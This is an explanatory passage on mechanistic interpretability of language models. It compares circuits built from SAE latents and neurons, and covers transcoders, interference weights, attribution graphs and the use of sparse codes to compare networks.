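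The comparison favors the latents because an error node counts as one component but contains a whole vector. Marks and colleagues acknowledged this and also tested circuits without error nodes. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes did limited harm, but removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model.

The circuit they interpreted was also less complete. To keep the number of latents manageable, they raised the threshold for inclusion. This left 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning that they account for only about a fifth of the behaviour. These nodes show a plausible method, in which the model detects whether the subject is singular or plural, detects the start of the relative clause, and moves the subject's number to the end of the clause.

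Arora and colleagues argue that the 1,500 coordinates were a poor baseline. Marks and colleagues called these coordinates neurons but took them from each layer's output. Every coordinate of an MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of all the layer's neurons, so a computation that uses one neuron can change nearly every output coordinate and appear spread across the whole layer.

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B using MLP neuron activations instead of MLP outputs, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE latents still did slightly better. To remove this difference, they changed how they estimate each neuron's effect. The new method treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a fixed factor, the one it applies on the current input, so a single backward pass gives all the effects. About 200 neurons then reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly,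 making neuron circuits about as small and faithful as circuits of SAE latents. Using neurons also avoids the SAE's reconstruction error.

This undermines the claim that circuits are sparse only in latents, at least for this task. Bigger or better SAEs might again give smaller circuits than neurons do, since the SAEs tested had only eight times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions. A small circuit may also be hard to read, because the test only counts how many neurons matter for choosing a verb, and each neuron may respond to several other things in other contexts. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

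### Transcoders

A circuit found on one set of sentences may not describe the model on others. Suppose an experiment shows that a latent for Polish surnames before an MLP layer activates some latent after it. An interpreter cannot determine from SAEs on either side of the layer whether Polish surnames always activate the later latent, or whether English surnames would too. Each latent is spread over many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the effect of one latent on another changes with the input.

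Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, address this with a transcoder, a wide layer with few active latents that imitates an MLP layer. It has the same form and the same kind of training loss as an SAE, but its target is different. It reads the MLP layer's input x and learns to predict the MLP layer's output:

z = ReLU(Ex + c), MLP(x) ≈ b + Dz.

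With a transcoder in place of each MLP layer, latent i in one layer contributes to the reading of latent j in a later layer by

zᵢ × (dᵢ · rⱼ),

where dᵢ is the direction that latent i writes and rⱼ is the direction along which latent j reads. The first factor depends on the input. The second depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. If a surname latent has the value 4 and the fixed weight is 0.3, it adds 1.2 to the later reading. To find out whether English surnames would also activate latent j, the interpreter can look up their fixed weight without searching for a suitable text.

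Dunefsky and colleagues used the same idea to find which tokens activate a latent. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the tokens with the largest fixed weights were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". These are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish, so one could guess from the weights alone what the latent responds to.

Training transcoders to imitate the layer did not make their latents harder to interpret than SAE latents. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers found a pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents.

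The formula covers only the direct path between two latents on the same token. When attention carries information from another token, the contribution also includes the attention score, which depends on the input. A transcoder also only approximates the MLP layer and could produce nearly the right outputs by a different method, so researchers still have to test its circuits on the original model.

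### Real connections and interference

The fixed weight can also mislead when features overlap. Suppose the next layer only needs to receive the value of each of the three colours unchanged. Ideally, the weight from each colour to itself would be 1, and the weights between different colours would be 0. But the network has only two dimensions to pass the values through, so the weights between different colours are −1/2. Someone reading these weights might conclude that the network uses green to suppress red, although the network would do better without that connection.

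Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. Finding the correct features does not remove them, because the features still have to pass through a space with too few dimensions. The researchers consider two definitions of interference, though they ask readers to treat the results of this informal note as preliminary. One is the difference between the actual weights and those that training would produce without this bottleneck. The other counts a weight as interference if removing it does not increase the model's loss.

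Two toy models, trained with different random seeds, each stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. The weights that the task needed were clearly positive in both models, while the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. The needed weights were also larger here, but in a more complicated toy model the two kinds overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not separate them. Testing every weight is impractical in a large model, because two layers with 131,072 latents each are connected by about 17 billion weights.

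The clearest evidence from a trained language model comes from Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only make the predictions worse, and the model works because its other paths outweigh it. Tokens can be identified without a dictionary, so a badly fitted latent cannot be the cause of this weight.

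Large weights are misleading for some latents but not others. A latent for Chinese text had its largest weights on Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters, but one for the ends of French and other European words had its largest weights on Arabic-script tokens.

Turner and colleagues then ranked the weights by how much each affects the model's output probabilities on real text. The weights with the largest effects nearly always helped the model, while some of those in the middle helped and others harmed it. When they removed the 70 per cent with the smallest effects, the loss rose by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3.

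This still leaves far too much to read. Written out as direct connections between tokens, positions, latents and outputs, the model has about 331 million weights, compared with 2.9 million parameters originally. Removing 85 per cent of them raises the loss by about 0.07 and leaves about 50 million. By a rough estimate, 2.4 per cent of the weights provide 90 per cent of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights for a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that further progress depends on finding better units than these latents and tokens. They also mention training transcoders so that each latent depends on only a few earlier ones.

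### Attribution graphs

Researchers can avoid most interference weights by explaining one prompt at a time. If a token activates 40 latents in each of two layers, only 1,600 of the 17 billion weights between those layers matter for that token. An interference weight from an inactive latent contributes nothing, because it is multiplied by the latent's activation, which is zero. Olah and colleagues say this was the main reason their team developed attribution graphs.

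*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs. The method replaces the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The graph for a prompt has nodes for the input tokens, active latents, transcoder errors and possible output tokens. Each arrow shows how much one node directly contributes to another. To test the graph, researchers change some of its latents in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

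The replacement score measures how much of the input tokens' influence on the output passes only through latents, without going through an error node. For an 18-layer model, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The average path from input to output was also shorter with the cross-layer transcoder, at 2.3 instead of 3.7. A single cross-layer latent can cover a feature that several layers write, which might otherwise need a latent in each of those layers.

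A cross-layer transcoder needs a larger dictionary because each latent has a separate writing direction for its own layer and every later one. In an 18-layer model, a latent in the first layer needs 18 writing directions, one in the second needs 17, and so on. On average, this is 9.5 times as many as with separate transcoders.

Lindsey and co-workers used such graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, plans rhymes and does arithmetic. When the model adds 36 and 59, some latents represent that the last digit is 5 while others represent roughly 40 plus 50, and together these lead to 95. The researchers judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples show what the method can do when it works, not how it performs on a typical prompt.

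Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, describes later replications and extensions of the method by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. An open-source library called *circuit-tracer* computes the graphs for any model that already has transcoders.

Arora and colleagues reproduced one of Lindsey's examples without transcoders. To answer a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to go from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with large effects on the answer and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that match the groups of latents in Lindsey's graph, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

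Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any one of the six groups altered the model's top answer, except for the group for the general concept of a state. Changing the value of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 such questions.

For at least some prompts, a reader can thus find the same steps in neurons as in latents, without training a dictionary. Knowing the prompt may help a reader interpret a polysemantic neuron, since most of its other meanings are irrelevant to a question about Dallas. However, Arora and colleagues knew from Lindsey's work which steps to expect, and they selected the 23 neurons by hand. Their result does not show how easily a reader could find an unexpected mechanism, such as the planned rhyme, in the neurons.

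### Comparing networks

Sparse vectors may also help show whether two networks represent the same things. Suppose both networks store three features in two dimensions. In network A, features 1 and 2 point in opposite directions along one axis, and feature 3 lies along the other. In network B, features 1 and 3 point in opposite directions along one axis, and feature 2 lies along the other.

Now take three texts, each with one of the features at value 1. The table shows the inner products between the texts' vectors.

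| | Texts 1 and 2 | Texts 1 and 3 | Texts 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vectors, network A | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation vectors, network B | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Correct sparse vectors, either network | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks represent exactly the same features, and a correct sparse code gives the same values in both, apart from the order of the latents. But the correlation between the first two rows is −0.5, so a comparison based on them would suggest that the networks represent the texts quite differently. No rotation turns one set of activation vectors into the other, because texts 1 and 2 are farther apart in network A than in network B.

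This comparison is harder to interpret with real dictionaries. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on the same activations from one network, a latent reappeared in only about 75 per cent of the other SAEs. So if two networks share 70 per cent of their latents, most of the apparent difference could come from fitting the SAEs. Researchers can estimate how much by first training several SAEs on each network and comparing those from the same network. They also need a control for shared latents, because SAEs trained on untrained networks find latents for individual words too.

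Researchers can use one dictionary to compare how two models behave. Peng and colleagues describe work that uses an SAE to represent the texts that different models write and then looks for latents that distinguish them. One finding was that the larger of two versions of OLMo 2, an open language model, was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Researchers can check such a difference by counting the spellings, without matching latents between the models.
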